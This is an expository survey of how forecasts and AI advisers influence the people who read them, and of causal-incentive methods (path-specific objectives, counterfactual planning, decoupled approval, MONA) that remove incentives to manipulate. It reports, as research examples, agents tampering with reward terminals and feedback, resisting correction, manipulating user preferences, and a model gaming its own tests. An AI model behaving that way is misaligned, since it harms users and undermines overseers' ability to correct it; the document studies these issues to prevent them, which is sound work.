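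The obvious alternative is a self-consistent forecast, which for the savers is 53%. Heitzig shows that this can go wrong when more than one forecast is self-consistent. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the company gets little money or effort, and its chance of success becomes 0.1. If it announces 0.9, everyone works harder and the chance becomes 0.9. A forecast of 0.8 would also be accurate, but it is unstable, because announcing a slightly different number would move the chance away from 0.8. All three forecasts are honest, and the oracle determines the company's prospects by choosing among them. Heitzig accepts that the answer influences people, since that is why they ask for it, but he wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose the influence.

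His solution is to report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines. In his worked version of the example, the construction goes like this:

1. Start with the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, which is 0.4.
2. Work out what would happen if it announced 0.4. The chance would fall to about 0.31, so add that number to the set.
3. Readers may settle on any part of the set and act on that. So work out what would happen for every possible selection of numbers from the set, and add the results.
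4. Repeat until nothing new appears, including any values that the results approach without reaching.

This gives the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct however people read it. A theorem about ordered collections of sets guarantees that this set exists. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary single probability.

For the start-up, the set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. If the answer has to be an interval, it runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The lower end is the chance of success without a forecast, and the upper end is the self-fulfilling value the founder would reach if she kept asking for an updated number. Heitzig also offers a wider interval, from 0.1 to 0.9, that includes every self-consistent forecast.

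An answer of "10% to 40%" protects the founder from an oracle that picks whichever future suits it. But it omits that her company would have a 90% chance if her investors believed in it, which may be the most useful thing she could learn. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts with no information would never arrive at 0.9. That is true of a person who only asks for forecasts, but a founder can also try to persuade her investors. The wider answer, "10% to 90%", includes 0.9 but doesn't show her how to reach it.

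### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

Another approach is to forecast what will happen after people read the answer, without rewarding the system for choosing a convenient answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a simple method, which is to publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and train the next forecast to match that rate as if it were fixed. In the start-up example, a first forecast of 0.4 leads to a success rate of 0.31, a forecast of 0.31 leads to 0.23, and the process ends up at 0.1. Any first forecast above 0.8 ends up at 0.9 instead. The system doesn't select the outcome to improve its score, but the forecast the founder receives still depends on where training happened to start.

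Bengio and colleagues impose a stricter condition, which they call consequence-invariant training. The Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, learns from a fixed dataset. Training may not reward or penalize it for the consequences of releasing its answers, and developers may not use those consequences to choose between versions of it. They can add consequences they later observe to the data for a future training run, as ordinary facts about the world. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because predicting an effect is different from being rewarded for causing it.

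Formally, the condition is roughly that if two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals whatever probability the Predictor gives, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a perfectly accurate Predictor could still steer the number. If the Predictor is consequence-invariant, any upward push at +5 must be matched by an equal downward push at −5, so it can't steer the number towards +10 from both positions. It could still steer the number towards zero, because that takes a downward push at +5 and an equal upward push at −5.

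The design treats a released answer as an intervention, much like the $do()$ in the savings graph. Before releasing the forecast $q$, the system checks whether

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\text{release } q)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of $y$ in situation $x$. If several values of $q$ pass, ordinary program code around the Predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses between them by written rules that outsiders can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none passes, it can release the value that comes closest. Heitzig suggests his own rule for this step, although it produces a set and the Scaffold releases a single answer.

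The founder would therefore get one number that remains true after she reads it, chosen by a rule she could look up. A rule that minimizes harm might well give her 0.9. That number would influence her as much as if the system had secretly preferred it, but she could find out why she got it and object to the rule. The design consists of requirements and proofs that rest on assumptions about training, and nobody has yet shown that a trained system meets the requirements.

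### A separate forecast for each action

The savings adviser could avoid most of these difficulties by saying, "If you save $400 a month, your chance is 80%; if you save $200, it is 30%." Those figures stay correct however many people read them and change their plans. They are also more useful than 40%, 53% or 60%, because users can see how much saving more would improve their chances.

Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have one correct answer if, once we know which action a person took, the forecast gives no further information about the outcome. If we know only the causal graph and not the strengths of the effects, only this condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. In their simplified Covid example, policymakers impose distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents a large outbreak. No single forecast can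 be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one lets it happen. But the pair "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, the forecast may affect the outcome by some route other than the action. For example, a pessimistic forecast may discourage the founder, so she runs the company worse. The forecast would then have to specify her morale as well as her plans. Second, the action and the outcome may share a hidden cause. Suppose disciplined people respond more quickly to a warning and are also more likely to reach the deposit at any level of saving. A warning then changes who is in the $400 group, and therefore the group's success rate, even though the effect of saving $400 on any one person hasn't changed.

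Scoring forecasts for accuracy may not produce the correct forecast, even when one exists. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a person will take whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the person takes the first option, and the expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the person takes the second, so the false claim is never tested. The expected penalty also falls to about 0.19, because the second option's outcome is easier to predict.

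One remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the penalty, so that steering people towards predictable options no longer improves the forecaster's score. This requires at least two observed cases for each action. Another remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person. Boeken and colleagues show that such a forecaster does best by leading the person to the better option, and that a small bonus for accuracy can keep the forecast for that option honest. This reward is an interventional target, and it protects the person only if the forecaster can't change the standard the person uses to judge the result.

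## When an objective rewards changing the user

An adviser can gain reward by changing the standard a person uses to judge it only if the advice affects that standard and the standard affects the adviser's reward. A causal influence diagram shows whether both are true. It is a causal graph that adds decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, which represent what the agent tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Other arrows show cause and effect, as in the earlier graph of the savings adviser. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to study whether developers can get an AI system to reveal what it knows, but they suit advice just as well. For the savings adviser, the decision is what to tell the user and the utility is the user's rating.

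### Defining the incentive

An agent may wish it could control things it cannot influence. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would like to control the weather, because it affects his grass, but his sprinkler has no effect on the weather. An older definition of incentives included such wishes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so.

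Carey and his coauthors proposed a narrower definition, which covers only variables that the agent's decision can affect and that in turn affect its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive.

Let $A$ be the agent's decision, $U$ its reward and $X$ some other variable. Write $X_a$ for the value $X$ would take if the agent made the alternative decision $a$. Then $U_{X_a}$ is the reward the agent would get if it kept to its actual decision but $X$ alone behaved as if the decision had been $a$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a situation $s$ that can arise and an alternative $a$ for which

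$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}\mid s] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid s].$$

Everitt and colleagues explain this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the reward, the agent has the incentive.

Suppose the savings adviser's reward is the rating after a year. Hype is then the best policy, with an average rating of 4.3. If users heard the hype but kept the taste for risk they would have had if the adviser had stayed silent, the average would be only 3.1. Because the two ratings differ, the adviser has an instrumental control incentive on users' preferences. It gains 1.2 points by making people keener on risk.

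### The path test

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows this incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$A \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow X \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow U.$$

"Allows" means that at least one system with that diagram has the incentive. If no path leads from $A$ to $X$, then $X$ is the same whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ does not affect the reward. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no incentive. For diagrams where a path does lead from $A$ through $X$ to $U$, the paper constructs a system in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are zero. The agent earns 1 by choosing 1, but it would earn 0 if $X$ took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0.

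A missing path therefore rules out the incentive in every system that the diagram describes correctly, however strong the effects are. Finding a path doesn't prove that a real system has the incentive, because that system may not resemble the one constructed in the proof. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it covers only a single agent that makes one decision optimally. Developers can treat a whole policy as one decision, but then they can't tell which step of a long conversation an incentive belongs to.

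The test also cannot distinguish teaching from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an AI system overseen by a person who can override it. Honest information and deception both affect the person's decision through what they observe, so the test finds an incentive on their observations in either case. Similarly, the savings adviser's accurate explanations raise the rating by changing what users believe, so the test finds an incentive on beliefs even if the adviser only gives such explanations. Removing every path through the user's mind would leave the adviser with no incentive to give advice, so the developer has to decide which parts of the user's mind the adviser should have no incentive to change.

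### A recommender that profits from changing opinions

Carey and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had warned that such a system may change people in ways that make them more predictable, because it can then show them things it knows they will click on. The diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → posts shown
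- original opinions → later opinions
- posts shown → later opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

In the diagram, a path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. The platform can do little about how posts affect opinions, but it can change the reward. The redesigned system earns reward for the clicks predicted from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow runs from the later opinions to this reward, so the path disappears.

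Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, has illustrated the difference with cats and pandas. A recommender lines up five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. The chance of a click on a cat post is always 50%. The chance for the first panda post is 40%, but anyone who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Working out the expected number of clicks gives these figures:

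| Sequence | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas, because the first panda post gives the user a taste for pandas, which makes them more likely to click on the other four. The redesigned system shows cats and gets less than half as many clicks, so a company that earns money from clicks might not adopt it.

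Rewarding actual clicks is an interventional target. The redesign resembles the value version of the counterfactual target, with the user's starting opinions as the baseline. The savings adviser's developer could make the same change by replacing the rating with the value of the result according to users' unaided preferences. The adviser could then no longer raise its reward by changing users' preferences, but it could still do so by changing their beliefs, so the value version doesn't rule out lying.

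### Changing opinions without an incentive to do so

The redesigned recommender can still influence people because the arrow from posts to later opinions remains. If every available post changes people's minds about something, any selection the system makes will too.

The redesigned system may also influence users as a side effect. Suppose that, with their original opinions, 60% of users would click on a furious political post and 50% on a cat post. The system shows the political post and users become angrier, although it isn't rewarded for their anger. One way to identify a side effect is to ask whether the system would act differently if opinions couldn't change. This system would still show the political post, so the anger is a side effect. But the system that shows pandas to maximize actual clicks would switch to cats, so users' new fondness for pandas was a means of getting clicks. Everitt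 and colleagues attribute a hypothetical of this kind to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and observe that it leads to the same path test.

Similar conditions apply to intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. By that standard, the redesigned system doesn't intend to make anyone angry.

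The distinction is little comfort to the angry user, but it has practical consequences. A system with an incentive to change opinions benefits from getting better at it, so it is likely to change them more as it becomes more capable. The redesigned system has no incentive to look for posts that make people angrier, but it has none to avoid them either. If a calm post and a furious one had the same predicted clicks, it would not favor either.

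### Swords, maces and correlated variables

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected that the redesign can fail when the variable it removes is correlated with one it leaves in. Their example is a mobile game whose matchmaking system earns reward when players buy equipment. The system can pair a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on the weapon's absence from their own kit, and buys it. To stop this, the developer rewards the system for the purchases it predicts the player would make if they still ranked the weapons as they did before the match.

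This works if the expensive weapon is the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, which is flashier than an ordinary longsword but no better in a fight. The new player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent uses, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. If the system predicts purchases from the original rankings, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gets no extra reward for choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

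Now suppose the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace. Watching an expert use a mace teaches the player how to fight with one, so the match changes both the player's rankings and their knowledge of the game. The longsword costs $5 and the mace costs $20.

| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's rankings | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | $5 |
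| Mace | Mace | Mace overrated | $20 |
| Mace | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

The redesign requires a prediction for the last row, but no player is ever in that position. The theory that rankings determine purchases and the theory that knowledge determines them both fit all the data perfectly. If the system has learned the rankings theory, it predicts $5 and has no reason to choose the mace. If it has learned the knowledge theory, it predicts $20 and sends in the opponent with the mace, just as it did before the redesign.

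Real data might contain a few players in the last row, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on what the artist did. The developer could get better evidence from an experiment, such as teaching some players to use the mace in a tutorial, without a humiliating defeat.

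The researchers who proposed the redesign agreed that a system without a control incentive can still influence a variable, especially one correlated with its reward. They said the concept of a control incentive describes which variables an agent uses as means to its goal, and that they had added the word "instrumental" to distinguish this from control as a side effect. Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than "side effect" suggests, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable the developer removed.

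Armstrong seems right about the practical danger, since players would face the same opponents and buy the same mace. But the example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the developer mistakenly left knowledge out of the diagram. Once we add it, a path runs from the choice of opponent through knowledge to predicted purchases, and the test shows an incentive there. Everitt and colleagues still list the question of when a system will use one variable as a proxy for another as an open problem.

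Holtman's answer was to treat knowledge the same way as rankings, so that the system predicts purchases from what the player knew and believed before the match. That removes the advantage of the mace. But he pointed out that the system could still raise sales in other ways, such as choosing an opponent who is sure to win and steal everything the player owns, so that the player has to buy replacements. Blocking more of these methods makes the system steadily worse at raising sales, and Holtman noted that if that is acceptable, it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

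A game company can pick opponents at random and the game still works. An adviser can't leave the user's knowledge to chance in the same way, because improving that knowledge is often the purpose of the advice. The adviser's developer therefore has to separate what users learn from how their preferences change, even though a single conversation may change both.

### Planning in a deliberately inaccurate world

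Holtman's method is more general than the recommender redesign. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, an agent has two models. The learning world represents the agent's real surroundings, where it gathers data. The agent finds the best action in the planning world, which its designers deliberately make inaccurate, and then takes that action in reality.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. In its first step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips for a reward of 10, or get no reward and use the terminal to enter a new function. The new function gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ at the next step, so an agent that plans with an accurate model takes over the terminal.

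The safer agent plans as if the reward function at the start will continue to apply, whatever anyone later types into the terminal. Under that assumption, tampering would gain it nothing and make it produce 10 fewer paperclips, so it makes the paperclips. The terminal still works, and if people enter a correction, the agent uses the corrected function to plan its next action.

The paper calls the agent indifferent to a variable if the agent's expected utility in the planning world would be the same whatever mechanism determined that variable. If the agent's decisions can affect a variable, but no path runs from those decisions through the variable to the agent's utility, the agent is indifferent to it. The recommender redesign has the same structure, since the recommender plans as if users' opinions never change, then shows the posts to real users, who do change their opinions.

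An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby, which makes dismantling it less attractive but doesn't remove every reason to do so. He distinguishes the direct incentive, which the planning world removes, from indirect incentives, which arise from the agent's other goals. For example, an agent that is indifferent to its stop button might still block access to it before threatening people into making paperclips, to make the threats more effective. Holtman therefore prefers to say that these designs suppress an incentive, not that they remove it.

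### Where the click predictor comes from

The redesign also depends on how the platform trains the model that predicts clicks. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In one example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, so choosing to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If that 90% chance fell to 10%, choosing to go right would succeed only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knew this would choose to go left.

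The paper represents such adaptation by adding a second node for each variable, for the mechanism that produces it. Arrows between these nodes show which mechanisms respond to which. In the mouse example, an arrow runs from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing a direction.

Suppose the platform in the panda example trains its click predictor on old sessions, some of which contained five panda posts in a row. In those sessions, the 40% of users who clicked on the first post also clicked on the other four. A predictor that receives the user's original opinions and the whole sequence of posts will learn this pattern and predict 2.00 clicks for the pandas. The redesigned recommender will then show pandas, even though no arrow runs from later opinions to its reward, because the formula for predicted clicks now includes the effect of pandas on people's opinions.

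If people stopped becoming fond of pandas, the records would change, and a newly trained model would predict fewer clicks. A recommender trained on those predictions would then switch to cats. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Their expanded diagram has a path from the mechanism behind users' later opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. The ordinary diagram doesn't show that path. This analysis applies to the recommender together with its training process, because a recommender that is never retrained wouldn't adapt.

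Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that Carey and his coauthors, who invented the redesign, probably had a different kind of predictor in mind. Carey and his coauthors had said that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggested assuming that the response to each post is independent of the others, or training the predictor on data in which each user sees only one post. Such single-post data would show 50% for cats and 40% for pandas, so the recommender would choose cats.

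Both suggestions have drawbacks. Responses to successive posts aren't independent, and showing each user a single post produces very little data. The system also needs an accurate model of each person's original opinions, which is hard to build from their clicks alone. Holtman pointed out that a platform would probably have to group similar users and pool their data, and that pooling makes it harder to distinguish opinions before the recommendations from opinions after them.

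Kenton's group concludes that developers can trust the path test only if no mechanism except the agent's policy responds to changes in other mechanisms. A click predictor trained on long sessions violates this condition because it responds to changes in how users react.

Treating only one part of a training system as the agent can also hide an incentive. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, learns to predict rewards, and another, the actor, chooses actions according to the critic's scores. A diagram in which only the critic is an agent may contain no incentive to affect the world, although the two components together clearly have one. Kenton and colleagues show that the incentive appears in a coarser diagram that treats the pair as a single agent.

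Chatbot developers could make a similar mistake with RLHF. The reward model scores an answer without new input from the user, so a diagram of one round of training has no path from the answer through the user's later preferences to the reward. But if the company keeps retraining the reward model on ratings from people the chatbot has already influenced, that path appears in a diagram of several rounds.

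## Counting only the effects that do not pass through the user's preferences

A developer usually can't stop advice from affecting what people want, but can stop those effects from counting towards the adviser's reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The system chooses each action as if the user's preferences would develop as they would under some default behavior, such as silence. Like Holtman's agents, it plans using a model of the world that its designers know to be inaccurate. Farquhar and his coauthors add a rule for which effects to leave out and several options for what the system should assume in their place.

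They divide the state of the world into two parts. The delicate part, $Z$, is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate steering, as a person's political opinions are. The robust part, $S$, is everything else. It might include the bandwidth a video recommender uses, since the company knows what bandwidth costs. Part of the state can be delicate even when everyone knows which outcomes are good. For example, if $Z$ is the program that computes the reward, a system that alters the program may also delete the penalty for altering it.

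In the savings example, the developer might treat users' taste for risk as delicate and their bank balances as robust. Users' beliefs are harder to classify, because an adviser with no incentive to change them also has no incentive to explain anything.

### The objective and how to compute it

Let $\bar a$ be the default action, here silence, and let $Z(a)$ be the preferences the user would have after the adviser does $a$. Write $Y(a, z)$ for the result of giving advice $a$ to a user whose preferences are then $z$. The interventional target maximizes $\mathbb{E}[Y(a, Z(a)) \mid x]$. The path-specific objective changes only the preferences:

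$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a,\, Z(\bar a)) \mid x\,\big].$$

Subtracting the result of the default action, $Y(\bar a, Z(\bar a))$, gives what Pearl in 2001 called a path-specific effect, the difference an action makes only through the permitted arrows. This subtracts the same amount for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

If users had kept their unaided taste for risk, hype would have earned an average rating of 3.1 after a year. Suppose the explanation would have earned 3.8, because it changes tastes only slightly.

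| | Silence | Accurate explanation | Hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after a year | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Same rating, with preferences as under silence | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Path-specific effect | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Training on the second row selects the explanation. Hype still scores slightly higher than silence, although it scored much lower under the value version of the counterfactual target. In the value version, hype gives users a taste for risk that leads them to buy the fund, and the adviser is penalized if the purchase is bad by their old preferences. In the path-specific calculation, users never acquire the taste, so they don't make those purchases and the adviser is not penalized. The path-specific objective therefore ignores harm done through preferences as well as reward gained through them. The value version has a different weakness, because it could still reward an adviser for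 giving a timid user a taste for risk if the user then made choices that served their original aims better.

Advice given over many sessions can affect preferences indirectly. It changes how much the user has saved, and growing savings may make them bolder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into later preferences from both the adviser's actions and the robust state. If $\pi$ is the policy the adviser expects to follow afterwards and $\mathcal{U}$ is its total reward, the objective for action $a$ is

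$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\ \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\ a}.$$

This is the total reward if the adviser does $a$ now and follows $\pi$ later, while the delicate state takes the whole course, $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, that it would have taken after $\bar a$. The procedure goes like this:

1. The developer draws a causal graph and marks the delicate parts of the state.
2. The developer chooses a default and estimates how the delicate state would develop under it. The estimate must not depend on the action the system is about to choose.
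3. For each candidate action, a simulation works out how the robust state would develop, holding the delicate state to that estimate.
4. The simulation adds up the rewards, and training favors the action with the highest total.
5. The system takes that action in the real world, where it may well affect the delicate state. The next decision starts from whatever state results.

With those arrows cut, no path runs from the action to the delicate state, so the graphical test finds no instrumental control incentive. The method needs a simulation because experiments can't in general measure these effects beyond a single step. It also requires the developer to observe the delicate state, which is difficult when that state is a person's tastes.

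### An agent with someone in its way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which runs beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, then the episode ends | Reward 1, then the episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the episode ends |
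| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. If the designers instead treat the person's position as delicate, they freeze it at its current value in the agent's calculation. Barging then leaves the person on the path in that calculation, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way for a reward of 1.

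A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, because the ordinary agent's plan would then total −1. But the designers would have to think of barging before they could penalize it. Freezing the person's position also removes the reward for frightening them away or tricking them into moving.

The agent still responds to where the person actually is. In another version, it acts at random 10% of the time and occasionally barges by accident. At the next step the frozen value is "in the river", so it takes the short path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for its accidents. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it often would be. But an adviser built this way would have no incentive to undo a taste for risk that it created by accident, just as the agent has no incentive to pull the person out of the river. It would recommend riskier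 products to suit the new taste.

### Three ways to fill in the preferences

The calculation needs a value for preferences that the user may never actually have. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

| Method | Value of the delicate state | Savings adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted default policy | What it would become if the default policy chose the actions | Taste for risk after a year of silence |
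| Drift rule | What a fixed rule predicts from its present value | Taste for risk, falling slightly each year with age |
| Frozen state | Its value at the start | Taste for risk when the user opened the app |

They regard the default policy as the most principled method, but it requires a model of how people would change under that policy. A drift rule requires only a good idea of how the delicate state normally develops. Freezing is easiest because it requires only a record of the starting value, but it suits preferences that change little. A saver's attitude to risk at 25, for example, is a poor guide to what they want at 60. The developer could freeze preferences again before each decision, as in the ice-cream example, but the starting value would then include the effects of earlier advice on the user. Which default is fair to the user is also an ethical question.

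### Older proposals in the same scheme

Several earlier designs are versions of this method. The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* uses the user's original opinions as the frozen state.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies similar ideas to agents that can change their own reward function. In its example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user will correct the function if the agent visits them, but the agent can also change it directly. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both objects and collects both.

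Freezing the reward function means judging every plan by the current one. An agent that does this will still avoid the user and keep collecting rocks if it foresees that a correction would change its later behavior. If it instead plans as though it will always follow the current function, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a counterfactual reward function, the one the user would have given the agent if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For example, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can then predict that the user would have switched the reward to diamonds, and it optimizes that reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a similar construction, in which the agent must maximize whatever reward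 people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on.

In these designs, the reward function is the delicate state, and the safe policy, or leaving the agent off, is the default. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. If an honest conversation about savings leads someone to realize that they want to retire early, the adviser would keep working towards the goals that person would have had without the conversation.

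Decoupled approval deals with feedback that the system can corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of an assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and learns to make the user easier to satisfy. Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and only that rating affects training.

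Suppose users would normally rate the explanation 6 out of 10 and hype 5, but hearing hype adds 3 points to any rating they then give. If they rate the advice they have just heard, hype gets 8 and the explanation gets 6. Now suppose the adviser gives each kind of advice half the time, then asks users to rate a kind chosen at random, independently of the one they heard. Half of the ratings of each kind will come from users who have just heard hype, so both averages rise by 1.5 points, to 7.5 for the explanation and 6.5 for hype.

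Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples and the distance between two blocks stores its feedback. An ordinary agent tampered with its feedback by moving the blocks in 78% of episodes. Agents trained with two versions of decoupled approval did so in 12% and 6%. An agent that received its true rewards directly, and so gained nothing by moving the blocks, disturbed them in 6%. Training on approval without decoupling gave rates of 26% and 18%, so much of the improvement came from training the agent only on immediate approval that judged each action's long-term merit. Using a trained detector to penalize tampering failed, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

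The theoretical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally. But hype might make users like risk more, and therefore like hype more. If the extra 3 points applied only to ratings of hype, the averages would be 6 for the explanation and 6.5 for hype, so training would favor hype again. Farquhar and colleagues classify decoupled approval as a default-policy method whose default is another sample from the system's own policy. This is a questionable baseline for preferences, because if the system mostly hypes, the baseline is an audience already used to hype.

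### A recommender that changes its readers

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news recommender that Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. At each step in the simulation, a user arrives, the recommender picks a type of article, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the recommendations come back more often, and all users are assumed to become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

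Each recommender in the simulation learns only from immediate results, so it has no obvious way to benefit from changing its users. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Some of the best score well because their earlier recommendations made their users more predictable, and copying them spreads that behavior. This training improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%.

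Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of any change it causes. They tried it in a simple game where cooperating loses a learner half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. A learner trained only on its present reward should not cooperate, but population-based training often led learners to do so. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, but it did not work well in the news recommender. Farquhar and colleagues say this is because the learners eventually return to the same copies, so the incentive is weaker but still there, and because the copies become less alike over time.

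In their own experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it measured how well each recommender would have performed if users' interests had followed a baseline. One baseline kept interests as they were at the start, another simulated them under random recommendations, and a third slightly increased each user's interest in their favorite topic at every step.

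Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training. The default policy, which made random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was similar, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually caused more of it, as its recommenders became more accurate.

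Interests drifted even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender increases the drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The path-specific score removed the extra drift that came from copying recommenders that had benefited from it, but it couldn't remove the drift that came from giving people what they wanted.

### Related work on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same incentive analysis to training language models but cuts more of the graph. Its method rewards a model for its current step, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later, and ignores the actual later results. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led it to write correct but trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA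 got lower measured rewards but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

A savings adviser trained with MONA would earn no reward today for making a user more willing to take risks next month. It also couldn't learn from how the user's savings turned out, except through the overseer's forecasts. A path-specific objective could still count the user's later balance. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy within a single answer, because a flattering answer can earn its reward immediately.

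*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) applies a counterfactual baseline to a model's own statements. It addresses models that give in to a confident user even though their internal belief hasn't changed. The method adjusts the model's internal activity, using what the model would have reported without the pressure as a reference, while still letting new evidence change the answer. A model trained only to resist pressure also resisted pressure phrased in unfamiliar ways, but it almost stopped responding to evidence.

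### Is unmotivated influence harmless?

Removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if the influence it still has as a side effect does no harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and face influences that pull in many directions. One harmful side effect is enough to show that something is unstable, but proving that it is stable is much harder.

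A developer could avoid relying on stability by rewarding the system for keeping the user's preferences constant. Krueger and colleagues argue that this is often worse than removing the incentive to change them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

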